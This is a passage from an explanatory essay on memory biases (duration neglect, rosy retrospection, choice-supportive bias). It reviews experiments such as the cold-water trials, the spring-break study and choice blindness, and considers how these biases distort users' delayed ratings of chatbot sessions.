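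A second experiment tested whether people neglect duration more when they judge from memory. Ninety-six students watched the same clips and then ranked them, supposedly to help the researchers choose clips for a pleasant and an unpleasant videotape. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among the half who knew about the ranking before they watched, and 0.12 among those who learned of it only afterwards. The difference is just short of statistical significance. If it is real, length counts for less when people judge from memory, as they normally do when they rate a session with a chatbot.

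### Knowing the length and not using it

The students who watched the film clips could clearly tell the long ones from the short ones. At the end of the session, they estimated that the long clips had lasted about twice as long as the short ones, though the true ratio was three.

The cold-water students also compared the lengths of their two trials on a scale from −5 to +5, and on average judged the ninety-second trial longer by 1.09 points. These judgements correlated at only 0.08 with their judgements of which trial had caused more discomfort. Their judgements of which trial had been colder at its worst were mostly wrong, but correlated with the discomfort judgements at 0.69. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students had information about length but did not use it, and they call the neglect "an attentional phenomenon".

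The cold-water evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because only 17 of the 32 students correctly said which trial was longer. For the other 15, poor memory or poor perception of time could explain why length didn't count.

A better test of the attention account is to direct people's attention to length and see whether their ratings change. Ariely and Loewenstein describe such an experiment by Rinot and Zakay (1999), who played people a series of annoying sounds. Some people rated only how annoying each sound had been, while others also judged how long it had lasted. The second group's annoyance ratings depended more on length. The extra question gave people no new information about the sounds, so it probably worked by making them think about the length, which they already knew.

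### Lists and graphs

Duration neglect also appears when people don't have to rely on memory, as with Varey and Kahneman's printed discomfort scores. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that presenting the scores as a list caused the neglect, because people find a list of numbers easier to average than to add.

In one experiment, 113 students rated episodes lasting 15 to 50 minutes, each described by a discomfort score for every five minutes. Some students saw the scores as lists, and others saw them as bar graphs with room for ten bars, so a 15-minute episode filled three places and left seven empty. Students who saw lists rated episodes of 15, 25 and 35 minutes about equally bad, while those who saw graphs rated each longer set as worse. A third group saw lists with ten slots, some of them empty, and neglected duration about as much as the first group.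 The empty space alone therefore does not explain why the graphs drew attention to duration.

A second experiment, with 120 students, showed how the graphs worked. Liersch and McKenzie cut off the axis where the episode ended, so that no empty places remained, and much of the neglect came back. The arithmetic for two of their episodes explains why:

| Episode | Average | Total | Share of a ten-bar graph | Share of a graph cut at the end |
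|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 (15 minutes) | 5 | 15 | 15% | 50% |
| 2-3-4-5-6-7-8 (35 minutes) | 5 | 35 | 35% | 50% |

Students seem to have judged how much of the frame the bars filled. That share rises with the total when the frame stays the same size, but follows the average when the frame shrinks to fit the episode. People can therefore take length into account without trying to add, provided that the display shows them the total.

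The same data weaken one of the original pieces of evidence for the peak-end rule. The list group's averages, like Varey and Kahneman's, fit a combination of peak and end very well. But when Liersch and McKenzie analysed each student separately, a plain average of all the scores best described 59 per cent of the list group, and peak and end best described 19 per cent. Most of these students ignored length but used every number in the list. It is uncertain how far this applies to lived experience, since people don't have a list of scores to look at when they rate a film or an operation.

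### What people think the question asks

Ariely and Loewenstein doubt that ignoring an experience's length when rating it is always a mistake. A colleague who asks how a trip to the Grand Canyon was wants to know how good the place is, and will decide separately how long to stay. Two weeks of slightly better-than-average days would not make the trip "wonderful", nor would having only one spectacular day make it "awful". A rating that ignores length is also useful in a person's own memory, because it is easier to reuse for a visit of a different length.

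They add that a true sum would make rating scales absurd. If 100 were the best possible total over a ninety-year life, a perfect day would score about 0.003.

On this view, people should give length more weight when they make a decision than when they give a rating. Ariely and Loewenstein also expected length to count for more when people compare experiences directly, because length may be hard to judge without a comparison. An experiment on hiring illustrates this problem. One job candidate had better grades, and the other had more experience in a programming language. People who saw both offered more money to the experienced candidate, while people who saw only one offered more to the candidate with better grades, presumably because they had no idea how much programming experience was a lot.

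Four experiments tested whether making decisions and comparing sounds each increase the weight people give to duration. All four used the same 27 unpleasant sounds, which lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and either held steady or changed in loudness. One group rated each sound separately. The second named the payment they would want for hearing each sound again, the third rated each sound against a standard sound, and the fourth chose between each sound and the standard. Decisions and comparisons both increased the weight of duration, and the difference was largest between the separate ratings and the choices.

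Kahneman replied that the design nearly guaranteed this result, because people who hear 27 sounds of three lengths will almost certainly notice length. He argues that in life, events come one at a time. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein set out the dispute together in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000). They agree that people use length when something makes it salient, that people are often right to leave it out of conversation, and that the cold-water choice alone doesn't demonstrate duration neglect.

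Kahneman still disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether people neglect length when they choose. He points to the colonoscopy patients, 89 of whom said a month later whether they would rather have another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. Their preference correlated at 0.01 with how long the procedure had taken. Ariely and Loewenstein answer that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time, and that the peak and end explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in that preference. Kahneman notes that the few patients who received no drugs showed no effect of length either. The question seems a poor test whoever is right, since most patients had probably never had a stomach X-ray.

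Familiarity may work much like a direct comparison. Morewedge and colleagues (2009), in *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity*, propose that people neglect duration when they judge an experience in isolation because they have nothing to compare it with, and that familiar experiences don't have this problem. A commuter, for example, can compare a forty-minute journey with the usual twenty.

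Whether length affects ratings can also depend on the pattern of the experience. In Ariely's earlier experiments with heat and pressure on the skin, length affected ratings of pain that rose and fell, but not ratings of constant pain. Even when length matters, its effect may not be proportional to how bad each minute is. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) found that people rated longer unpleasant noises as worse, but by about the same amount whether the noise was loud or soft. If a person judged electric shocks this way, an extra second at 110 volts would worsen their rating no more than an extra second at 10 volts.

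### Ten turns or forty

Suppose two people bring the same spreadsheet problem to different chatbots and give each turn a momentary rating from −5 to +5. One chatbot solves the problem in 10 turns and the other takes 40, with the same proportions of good and bad turns.

| | 10 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at +1, −3 and +3 | 1, 6 and 3 | 4, 24 and 12 |
| Total | −8 | −32 |
| Average | −0.8 | −0.8 |
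| Peak-end value (peak −3, end +3, equal weights) | 0 | 0 |

The slow session is four times as bad as the other in total experienced utility, but both would get the same number of stars under the plain average or the peak-end rule.

Real sessions would rarely match this closely, because irritation tends to build, as it did during the unpleasant films. If the worst turn of the long session fell to −4, the session's peak-end value would drop from 0 to −0.5. The thirty extra turns would lower the slow chatbot's score only because one of them felt worse than any turn in the short session.

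This example extends findings from films, noises and pain to conversations, and some features of a chatbot session could make length matter more. Kahneman and colleagues expected length to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people anticipated, so someone who had set aside five minutes might give a forty-minute session a lower rating. A person who does the same task every week also knows how long it should take. But users usually rate one session on its own, and they never see the ten-turn version of the same conversation.

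Users may also leave out length on purpose. A user who is asked how a session went may describe the quality of the help, as the traveller describes the Grand Canyon, and assume the company already knows how long the session took. The star rating is then honest but reflects almost nothing about the user's time. A developer who trains on these ratings as a measure of the whole session, with no separate penalty for time, would treat the two chatbots as equally good.

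The user could make a similar mistake when she decides which chatbot to open next. Ariely and Loewenstein think that remembering an experience without its length leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and could predict it well from the length of past experiences. They consider that combination very rare. Using a slow chatbot comes close, since the user can't tell in advance how many turns a problem will need and can stop early only by giving up the answer.

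## Rosy retrospection

Rosy retrospection is the claim that people remember an event more favourably than they rated it while it was happening. Neither the peak-end rule nor duration neglect implies this, because a memory dominated by the worst moment can just as easily be too negative.

Researchers look for rosy retrospection by asking people similar questions before, during and after an event. *A theory of temporal adjustments of the evaluation of events* (Mitchell and Thompson, 1994) pairs it with rosy prospection, which is expecting more enjoyment than the event delivers. Together they are known as the rosy view. For example, a traveller might expect a trip to rate 4.5 out of 5, give it an average of 3.8 while she is there, and remember it as 4.4. Her expectation was 0.7 too high and her memory is 0.6 too high. Someone who compared only her expectation and her memory would see a drop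 of 0.1 and conclude that the trip went almost exactly as she expected.

### Three trips

Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, followed people through a tour of Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle trip in California. On all three trips, people expected to enjoy themselves more than they did, and afterwards remembered enjoying themselves more than they had. In a survey of holiday research, *Wish you were here?*, Jarrett (2011) points out that the ratings people gave during the trips were generally positive, so people were remembering good trips as even better.

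*Vacation*, an Association for Psychological Science article for general readers, reports the most striking figures, which come from the bicycle trip. Only 5 per cent of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, but 61 per cent said during the trip that they were. As little as a week later, 11 per cent remembered having been disappointed. If the same cyclists answered each time, at least four in five of the disappointed ones no longer reported it. Some of them may not have forgotten anything, though. A cyclist disappointed by one wet afternoon could reasonably say later that the trip as a whole had not been a disappointment.

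Mitchell and colleagues found that people had more negative thoughts during an event than before or after it. These thoughts seemed to come from distractions, disappointment and a less positive self-image. Within days of the event, people's ratings of it had recovered.

Later researchers cite Robert Sutton's 1992 study of Disneyland visitors and unpublished data on Chicago Marathon runners as showing a similar discrepancy between experience and memory. A marathon hurts, so the effect may not require an event that is pleasant throughout. But people choose and look forward to marathons, tours of Europe and trips to Disneyland, so these studies can't show whether people also come to remember dull or unwelcome events more fondly.

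### Spring break, seven times a day

*What to Do on Spring Break* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) measured the experience more closely and tested whether the gap between experience and memory matters for what people want to do next. It covered 41 students whose spring holidays lasted eight days on average. About two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how strongly they would feel each of five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions, on a scale from 0 to 6. They also said how much they agreed with three general statements, such as "I think this break will be fun."

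During the holiday, each student carried a handheld computer that beeped at seven random times a day and displayed the same questions in the present tense. The students answered the general statements from memory two to four days after the break, and again about four weeks after it. About five weeks after the break, they rated how much they would like to take the same holiday again, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

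Enjoyment and pleasant emotion followed the rosy pattern. The students' average ratings during the break were lower than their predictions and their memories, by more than half a standard deviation in every comparison. Wirtz and colleagues had not expected the same pattern for unpleasant emotion, but the students also predicted and remembered more irritation, guilt, sadness and worry than they reported during the break.

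Wirtz and colleagues then put prediction, experience and memory into one statistical model, and only memory explained the wish to repeat the trip. The ratings from the holiday were closely related to the later memories, but where the two differed, the wish to go again matched the memory. This held for enjoyment and for both pleasant and unpleasant emotion. Memory had guided the choice in the cold-water trials too, and Kahneman reported that it did so even after researchers had explained the difference between the two trials.

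The timing of the questions may have favoured memory as a predictor. The model used memories reported four weeks after the break, and students were asked about going again only a week later, so whatever they thought of the trip that month would have influenced both answers. However, the measure of experience averaged dozens of reports, which made it much more reliable than a single questionnaire, and it still added nothing to the prediction. Even so, with 41 students, a small direct effect of experience would be easy to miss. Wirtz and colleagues also measured students' wish to go again rather than an actual decision to book a second holiday.

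### How a memory improves

Mitchell attributes rosy retrospection to the small irritations of a trip, "a barrage of minor distractions" that people neither anticipate nor remember. A slow queue or a dispute about the map lowers the rating at that moment, but it is too ordinary to come to mind a month later. This fits the evidence that people rate an experience by what they can remember, because a mild irritation is not intense and usually doesn't come at the end. Mitchell's explanation also accounts for why expectation and memory resemble each other, since both leave out these irritations.

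People can also remember the facts of an unpleasant event but not how it felt. The economist George Loewenstein, a former mountain climber, says that mountaineers return to climbing partly because they can't recall how it felt to be cold, hungry, exhausted and terrified, even though they know they were miserable.

Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!*, describe a related process called the fading affect bias, in which the feeling attached to an unpleasant event fades faster than the feeling attached to a pleasant one. Suppose the best and worst moments of the tax session left feelings of equal strength, +3 and −3, and that the good feeling halves every four weeks and the bad one every two (these rates are invented). After four weeks the good feeling is at +1.5 and the bad one at −0.75. The two feelings cancelled out on the day, but now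 they add up to +0.75, even though the woman hasn't forgotten any facts about the session.

The fading affect bias concerns how a memory feels now, not what a person remembers having felt. The woman might say, correctly, that she was furious at the time and that it no longer bothers her. The bias changes her rating of the past only if she infers her earlier feeling from her present one, and a quick request for a star rating gives her little reason to separate the two. Walker and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for cheerful recollections, that people find more of the events in their lives pleasant than unpleasant to begin with. Much of what looks like a flattering memory may therefore be accurate.

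Another explanation, proposed by Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore in 2002, is that people fill gaps in memory with general beliefs. When asked how an event felt, people draw on particular moments while they can still recall them. As those moments become harder to recall, people rely more on their beliefs about themselves and about what such events are usually like. Someone who no longer remembers the third day of a beach holiday still believes that beach holidays are relaxing.

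The spring-break students provide some evidence for this. Their predictions before leaving influenced their memories, over and above what they reported during the break. Expectation and memory may agree so well because people construct both from the same belief.

Beliefs can also come from outside sources. In an experiment Jarrett describes, half of 129 people who had been to Disneyland saw an advertisement for it featuring Bugs Bunny, then read another visitor's account of meeting him there. Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros character, so nobody could have met him at Disneyland, but 36 per cent of this group said they had, compared with 8.7 per cent of those who saw an ordinary advertisement. The experiment tested memory of a fact, but remembered feelings are probably no harder to alter, since no record exists to contradict them.

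These explanations make different predictions. If people forget irritations, their memories should improve, and may do so quickly. Mitchell and colleagues saw the improvement within days, which fits forgetting better than a slow fading of feeling. If people fall back on their beliefs, their memories should become rosier when the belief is favourable and worse when it is gloomy. In 1989, Cathy McFarland, Michael Ross and Nancy DeCourville found that women who believed more strongly that menstruation is distressing remembered worse symptoms than they had recorded at the time.

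### Bad feelings that grow in memory

Many studies find that people overstate in retrospect how bad they felt. This is part of a general pattern that psychologists call the memory-experience gap. When people rate a whole day or week, they tend to rate their feelings as more intense than the average of the ratings they gave during it. The gap appears for pleasant feelings, is especially consistent for unpleasant ones, and has also been found for physical symptoms such as pain and fatigue.

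Talya Miron-Shatz, Arthur Stone and Kahneman examined rosy retrospection for ordinary days in *Memories of yesterday's emotions* (2009). They used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. In two studies, of 810 and 615 women, they compared these reports with how the women remembered the day overall, and found that the women overstated its unpleasant feelings. The women also rated the episodes from memory, a day late, so the comparison isn't quite one of memory against experience. It does show that people's summary of a day can differ from their ratings of its episodes even when they have just gone through the episodes one by one.

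In work published in 2024, people who recalled how they had felt after the attacks of 11 September 2001 or during the COVID-19 pandemic tended to remember stronger bad feelings than they had first reported. Their memories were related to both their original feelings and their feelings at the time of recall. In the pandemic data, the more people's well-being had improved, the less they distorted their earlier feelings in memory.

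Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024), in *The "memory-experience gap" for affect does not reflect a general memory bias*, reject the usual reading of these findings, that people generally overestimate their past feelings. Such a gap can arise with no failure of memory. For example, a man might report his irritation ten times in a day on a scale from 0 to 6, giving 0 eight times and 4 twice, for an average of 0.8. Asked in the evening how irritated he was, he may remember the day perfectly and still answer 3, because he takes the question to be about the times when he was irritated. A careless answer is also much more likely to be too high than too low, because his average is so close to the bottom of the scale.

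Wirtz and colleagues explain their unexpected result in a similar way. When people predict or remember a holiday, they think of its good and bad moments but leave out the stretches when nothing much happened, so they overestimate both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. This explains the separate emotions well, but not why overall enjoyment also rose, since a person who exaggerated the good and the bad equally would reach about the same overall verdict.

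### What decides the direction

The studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. Many of those that find exaggerated bad feelings ask people to rate each emotion separately, on a scale that runs from absent to strong. The rosy-view studies also ask for an overall verdict, such as whether the trip was fun. The spring-break students answered both kinds of question, and they remembered stronger unpleasant emotions but a better trip overall than they had reported at the time. A star rating is an overall verdict, so it is more likely to show the rosy pattern, at least after a voluntary and mostly pleasant experience.

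The strength of the bad moments also matters, because people forget small things more easily than frightening ones. Ed Diener, who co-wrote the spring-break study, remembered almost nothing of a family holiday in Cancun except that a hotel employee had climbed along a seventh-floor ledge and into the room where his wife had just come out of the shower. He thought the trip had probably been 99 per cent pleasant, but he never wanted to go back. Simon Kemp and colleagues surveyed 49 holidaymakers before, during and after their trips, and found that remembered happiness was most strongly associated with happiness in the most memorable or unusual 24 hours, which are good on most holidays but were bad on Diener's.

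In 1994, Mitchell and Thompson tried to predict when rosy retrospection occurs. According to Psychology in Action's *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*, they proposed that it is more likely for events that are pleasant, that involve no important decision, and in which a person takes part and has some control. Expectations seem to matter too. Some consumer researchers suggest that memories turn rosy because they become more abstract with time, but a 2024 test found that this idea did not hold for events that people had expected to go badly.

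A later event can also change what an earlier one means. Linda Levine and colleagues, in *Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, conclude that whether people over- or underestimate a past emotion depends on how their attention to the event and their appraisal of it change over time. They also find that people remember how intense an emotion was more accurately than how they felt in general. Missing a train becomes a good story if it led to a friendship, but if someone lost a job over it, the memory gets worse every time he thinks of it. Similarly, a refund would make the thirty bad minutes of the tax session seem trivial, while a penalty for a wrong return would make them seem like a warning the woman had ignored.

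### Rating an assistant a month later

None of these studies concerned software, so applying them to a chatbot is an inference. But many uses of an assistant resemble Mitchell and Thompson's conditions, because the user chooses to begin, takes an active part and can stop, and little usually depends on the answer. The assistant's typical faults, such as ignoring a formatting instruction or mixing up two columns, are also the kind that people forget, and each takes a minute or two to correct.

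When the particular session has faded, the user still has an opinion of the product. A simple formula shows what this does to a delayed rating D:

D = m·S + (1 − m)·B

Here S is the rating she would give if she remembered the session in full, B is how good she thinks the assistant generally is, and m is the share of her answer that still comes from the session. Suppose B is +2 on the scale from −5 to +5, and m falls from 0.8 soon after the session to 0.2 a month later. These values are invented, and the formula leaves out anything she learns in the meantime.

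| | Bad session | Good session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered in full | −2 | +3 | 5 |
| Soon afterwards (m = 0.8) | −1.2 | +2.8 | 4 |
| A month later (m = 0.2) | +1.2 | +2.2 | 1 |

After a month, the user rates the bad session as mildly good, and the good session's rating has fallen slightly because it was above the user's general opinion. If every rating rose by the same amount, a developer comparing two versions of an assistant could ignore the rise. The shrinking gap between the ratings is more harmful, because the developer can barely tell from them which session went well.

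Opinions of the product, meanwhile, count for more. If two users had the same bad session, but one believes the assistant is generally good (+2) and the other has no view either way (0), the formula gives +1.2 and −0.4 respectively a month later. That gap of 1.6 is larger than the gap between the bad session and the good one. Advertising, reviews and a friend's enthusiasm could therefore raise a delayed rating without any change in the assistant.

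Repeated failures may limit rosy retrospection. A user who has corrected the same mixed-up columns ten times may forget the separate occasions but come to believe that the assistant is bad with columns. The failures would then lower B, and the delayed rating would reflect them better than a rating of any one session could. But she has to notice the pattern, which is easier when the same fault recurs than when the assistant gets a date wrong on Monday and ignores an instruction on Thursday.

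The spring-break results suggest that seeing whether satisfied users come back is a weak check on delayed ratings, because the wish to repeat an experience depends on how people remember it. Schwarz and Xu (2011) similarly argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices* that the expectations, choices and memories of consumers in general agree with one another, which makes it harder to learn from experience. A user who remembers the assistant as helpful will rate it as helpful, expect it to help next time and open it again, even if she spent most of last month correcting its columns.

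## Choice-supportive bias

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember a chosen option as better, or a rejected one as worse, than it was. It depends on having made a choice, whereas rosy retrospection can improve the memory of an event whether or not the person had an alternative. A man who chose between two flats may remember his own as the one with the sunny balcony, though the other flat had it.

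Two related findings are often also called choice-supportive bias. People may come to like something more because they chose it, without misremembering its features, and they may defend a choice they never made. The evidence for these effects differs in strength, and they need different remedies. A written record can correct someone who misremembers which flat had the balcony, but it can't show that he now likes his flat more than he should.

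### Crediting the wrong option

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to make hypothetical choices and later tested their memory of the options. In one version, 142 students chose between two job candidates, Marisa and Luke, who each had four good features, such as "quite intelligent", and four bad ones, such as "easily discouraged". After five minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, the students saw the sixteen features mixed with four new ones and said whether each had belonged to Marisa, Luke or neither. Other students chose between blind dates or roommates, and some of them took the memory test after 45 minutes.

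Mather and colleagues measured the bias by adding the share of good features that a student credited to option A and the share of bad ones she credited to B, then subtracting the share of bad features credited to A and the share of good ones credited to B. If each roommate has five good and five bad features, a student with a perfect memory scores 0. A student who credits six of the ten good features and four of the ten bad ones to A, and the rest to B, scores (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 in favour of A.

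The researchers then standardized the scores within each scenario to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. This removes any advantage an option had across the whole group, so the scores measure how far students' memories leaned towards their own choice relative to the group average.

| Choice | Students | Delay (minutes) | Bias, all features | Good features | Bad features |
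|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates | 77 | 45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates, asked to reject one | 207 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Students' memories favoured the chosen option in all five groups, mainly because they credited it with good features. They seldom made the rejected option look worse. The effect is modest. Students matched 74 to 87 per cent of the good features they recognised to the correct option, and 84 to 95 per cent of the bad ones.

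Mather and colleagues explain the errors by source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. People who remember a statement but not the speaker tend to assign it to whoever seems likely to have said it. They may attribute "I'm pro-choice" to a speaker they know is a Democrat, though a Republican said it. People can use their own past choices as the same kind of clue. A student who remembers "quite intelligent" but not which candidate it described can reason that she presumably picked the better candidate, so it probably described the one she chose.

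Outside the laboratory, this would often be a good guess, because people usually choose the option with more to recommend it. In the experiment, the two options had equal numbers of good and bad features, so students who guessed this way made errors.

At least part of the bias arises when people try to remember. In three of the five groups, students' attributions of the new features, which had belonged to neither option, also favoured the option they had chosen. The students could not have paid attention to those features while choosing, so the bias cannot come only from their having paid more attention, before they chose, to the good points of the candidate they were leaning towards.

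### What people believe they chose

If people use their choice as a clue when remembering the options, their memories should favour whichever option they think they chose, even if they are wrong. *Memory attributions for choices* (Henkel and Mather, 2007) reported a test of this with 80 students who made five choices about such things as cars, flats and summer internships. When the students returned two days later, 50 misremembered at least one choice. In those cases their memories favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen.

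That result has another possible explanation. A student who vividly remembers the rust on the black car may conclude that he rejected it and that the comfortable seats belonged to the red one. His memory of the cars would then shape his belief about which one he chose, rather than the reverse.

In a second experiment, Henkel and Mather therefore manipulated students' beliefs about which options they had chosen. Sixty-one students returned a week after choosing and received a form on which the experimenter had circled the option each student had supposedly picked. For two of the four choices analysed, the experimenter had circled the option the student had rejected. The analysis covered the 48 students who voiced no doubts and gave reasons for both of the false choices. Their bias towards the circled option was 0.50 standard deviations when the reminder was false and 0.47 when it was true.

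This is the best evidence that belief alone can produce the bias. The experimenters decided which reminders would be false, so the students' original leanings can't explain why their memories favoured those options. But the estimate applies only to people who accepted the reminder.

Students also found features more vivid, and were more confident about them, when they had assigned those features in line with their supposed choice. This was true even of features that neither option had, which scored 3.02 on a five-point scale when they supported the supposed choice and 2.77 when they didn't. A user who clearly remembers that a plan included something may therefore be no more reliable than one who only thinks it did.

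People can show choice-supportive bias for options they didn't choose themselves. In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel assigned some participants an option and told them either that it was selected at random or that it was in their best interest, given their personality profile. Those who believed the option was in their best interest showed the same bias as people who had chosen freely, while those who believed it was random did not. An AI assistant that presents a single plan as the best fit for the user might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't involve software.

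### Which errors the evidence supports

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed this research and sorted the errors into four types. Their examples concern a choice between two houses:

- Misattribution is crediting the chosen house with the wonderful view that the other one had.
- Fact distortion is remembering the chosen house as 500 metres from work when it was a kilometre away.
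- False memory is remembering that the chosen house was well insulated when neither description mentioned insulation.
- Selective forgetting is remembering that the chosen house was near work and forgetting the hole in its roof.

Lind and colleagues consider the evidence solid only for misattribution, and only when researchers show people a list of features and ask which option each belonged to. All the studies of this kind that looked for the bias found it. One study that asked people to write down whatever they could remember, without a list, found no bias. That is a reason for caution about applying the finding to ratings, since a company that asks for a star rating doesn't supply a list of features either.

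The delays in this research are also short. The longest was two days, apart from the false-reminder experiment, which Lind and colleagues excluded because the reminder gave people new information. One study compared two days with thirty minutes and found no overall difference in the size of the bias. Applying the finding to a rating collected after a month is an extrapolation, and it isn't obvious that the bias would keep growing.

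Some conditions that strengthen the bias apply to a choice between two drafts of the same plan. One study found more bias for features that people could compare directly across options, such as two prices or two completion dates. Another found that after a long delay, people credited the chosen option with more good features when the two options had been about equally attractive. Younger adults also became more biased after thinking about how they had felt about the options. If that holds more widely, asking users how satisfied they feel may produce more distortion than asking what the plan contained.

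### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, Jack Brehm published the first experiment on whether choosing changes liking. In his design, called the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down, an effect called spreading.

Most psychologists explained spreading with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel discomfort after a choice because the rejected item has good points and the chosen one has bad points, so they adjust their attitudes until the discomfort goes away. For more than fifty years, researchers took spreading as evidence that this happens.

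Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the design would produce spreading even if nobody's liking changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. The choice shows which one the person already preferred, and that one is likely to get the higher rating the next time.

Suppose a hundred people each rate posters A and B a 6. Half of them actually like A at 7 and B at 5, and the other half the reverse. Every rating is randomly one point too high or too low, and these are the people whose errors happened to bring both ratings to 6. They all choose the poster they like more, and then rate both again.

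| | First rating | True liking throughout | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen poster | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Rejected poster | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The chosen poster appears to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, though no one's feelings changed. If the experimenter grouped the ratings by poster name instead of by choice, both posters would still average 6. The ratings would still appear to spread if a quarter of the people chose the poster they liked less, with second ratings averaging 6.5 for the chosen poster and 5.5 for the rejected one.

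Comparing choosers with a control group that only rated the items twice does not solve the problem. Researchers who did this usually excluded the choosers who had picked the item they rated lower, about a quarter of all choosers. Their second ratings were the most likely to move the other way, and similar people remained in the control group.

A study of four-year-olds shows how easily a slight existing preference can be mistaken for a change in liking. The children chose between two stickers that they liked equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third that they had also liked equally. Only 37 per cent picked the rejected one, compared with an expected 50 per cent. But suppose a child has a slight order of preference among stickers A, B and C. Once she picks A over B, the only possible orders are ABC, ACB and CAB, and B beats C in just one of them. She should therefore pick B about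 a third of the time, close to the observed 37 per cent, even if her liking has not changed.

Chen and Risen then measured how much spreading occurs before a choice. Eighty people ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The others chose after the second ranking, so the choice could not have influenced it, yet their chosen and rejected prints had moved apart by 1.75 places.

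In a second experiment, 100 people chose knowing they would be given the print they picked, which should have made the decision matter more to them. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of statistical significance. So about half of the apparent effect in this experiment, and four-fifths in the first, can be explained without any change in liking.

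In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though part of the result can be recovered. They also pointed out that spreading occurs in experiments that should be free of the flaw. However, the art-print experiments don't depend on the proof, and in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) reproduced the false effect in a computer simulation where every participant's true liking stayed fixed.

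Researchers have since tried designs in which the choice can't reveal any existing preference. In one, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed only nonsense strings of letters. They then learned which destinations they had supposedly picked, and rated those destinations more highly than before. When a computer made the choice at random, their ratings didn't change.

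Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies they thought had dealt with the problem properly, including Chen and Risen's two. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. The 0.26 figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from so few studies.

The later evidence is mixed. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman conducted a meta-analysis of studies without the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large online experiment with a preregistered analysis, found no such effect when people chose between risky options. Choosing something probably makes people like it a little more, but the effect is much smaller than textbooks used to claim and may not occur for every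 kind of decision.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which people looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs, so people were holding the face they had turned down. They rarely noticed, and they gave reasons for choosing it. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

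Memory for features plays little part here, because the face was in the person's hand and only seconds had passed. The failure is in comparing what people intended with what they received. Their explanations can't describe how they decided, because they had chosen the other face. Henkel and Mather's students did much the same a week after choosing, and only four of the 61 said they thought they had picked something else.

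In later experiments, people who saw the same pairs of faces again were more likely to prefer the face that the experimenter had falsely told them they chose. Partners who chose together were also more likely to change a choice if the experimenter had tampered with it, even though either of them could have remembered the original decision.

Chen and Risen's objection doesn't explain these results. The experimenter determines which face a person seems to have chosen, and a stable preference would lead the person to favor the face they originally chose. Choice blindness is therefore some of the better evidence that a supposed choice can change liking. It also suggests treating the comments users attach to ratings with care, because a fluent reason for preferring an answer may have had nothing to do with why the user picked it.

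### Two plans and a rating a month later

Suppose a man who is moving house asks an assistant for help, and it drafts two plans. Plan A does everything on one Saturday and costs less, while plan B keeps the Sunday free in case something goes wrong. He picks A, and the move goes as planned. A month later, the company asks him to rate the plan and explain his rating. He gives it +4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and praises it for including a spare day, which was actually a feature of plan B.

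He remembers that one of the plans had a spare day, and he remembers choosing A, so he attributes the spare day to A. Experience corrects this kind of error only when the person needs the missing feature. He never needed the extra day, so nothing that happened during the move could have corrected him. If the van had broken down on Saturday, he would have quickly found out that A had no time for it.

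His rating contains some new information, since he now knows that the move went smoothly. But it also reflects the preference for a cheap, simple plan that led him to choose A, and perhaps a little extra liking that came from choosing it. The company learns nothing from either of these that it hadn't already learned from his choice.

The company can't conclude that his memory is biased just because his rating agrees with his choice. As in the poster example, a person with stable tastes and a perfect memory would tend to approve of what he chose. For the same reason, the agreement is weak evidence that plan A was good.

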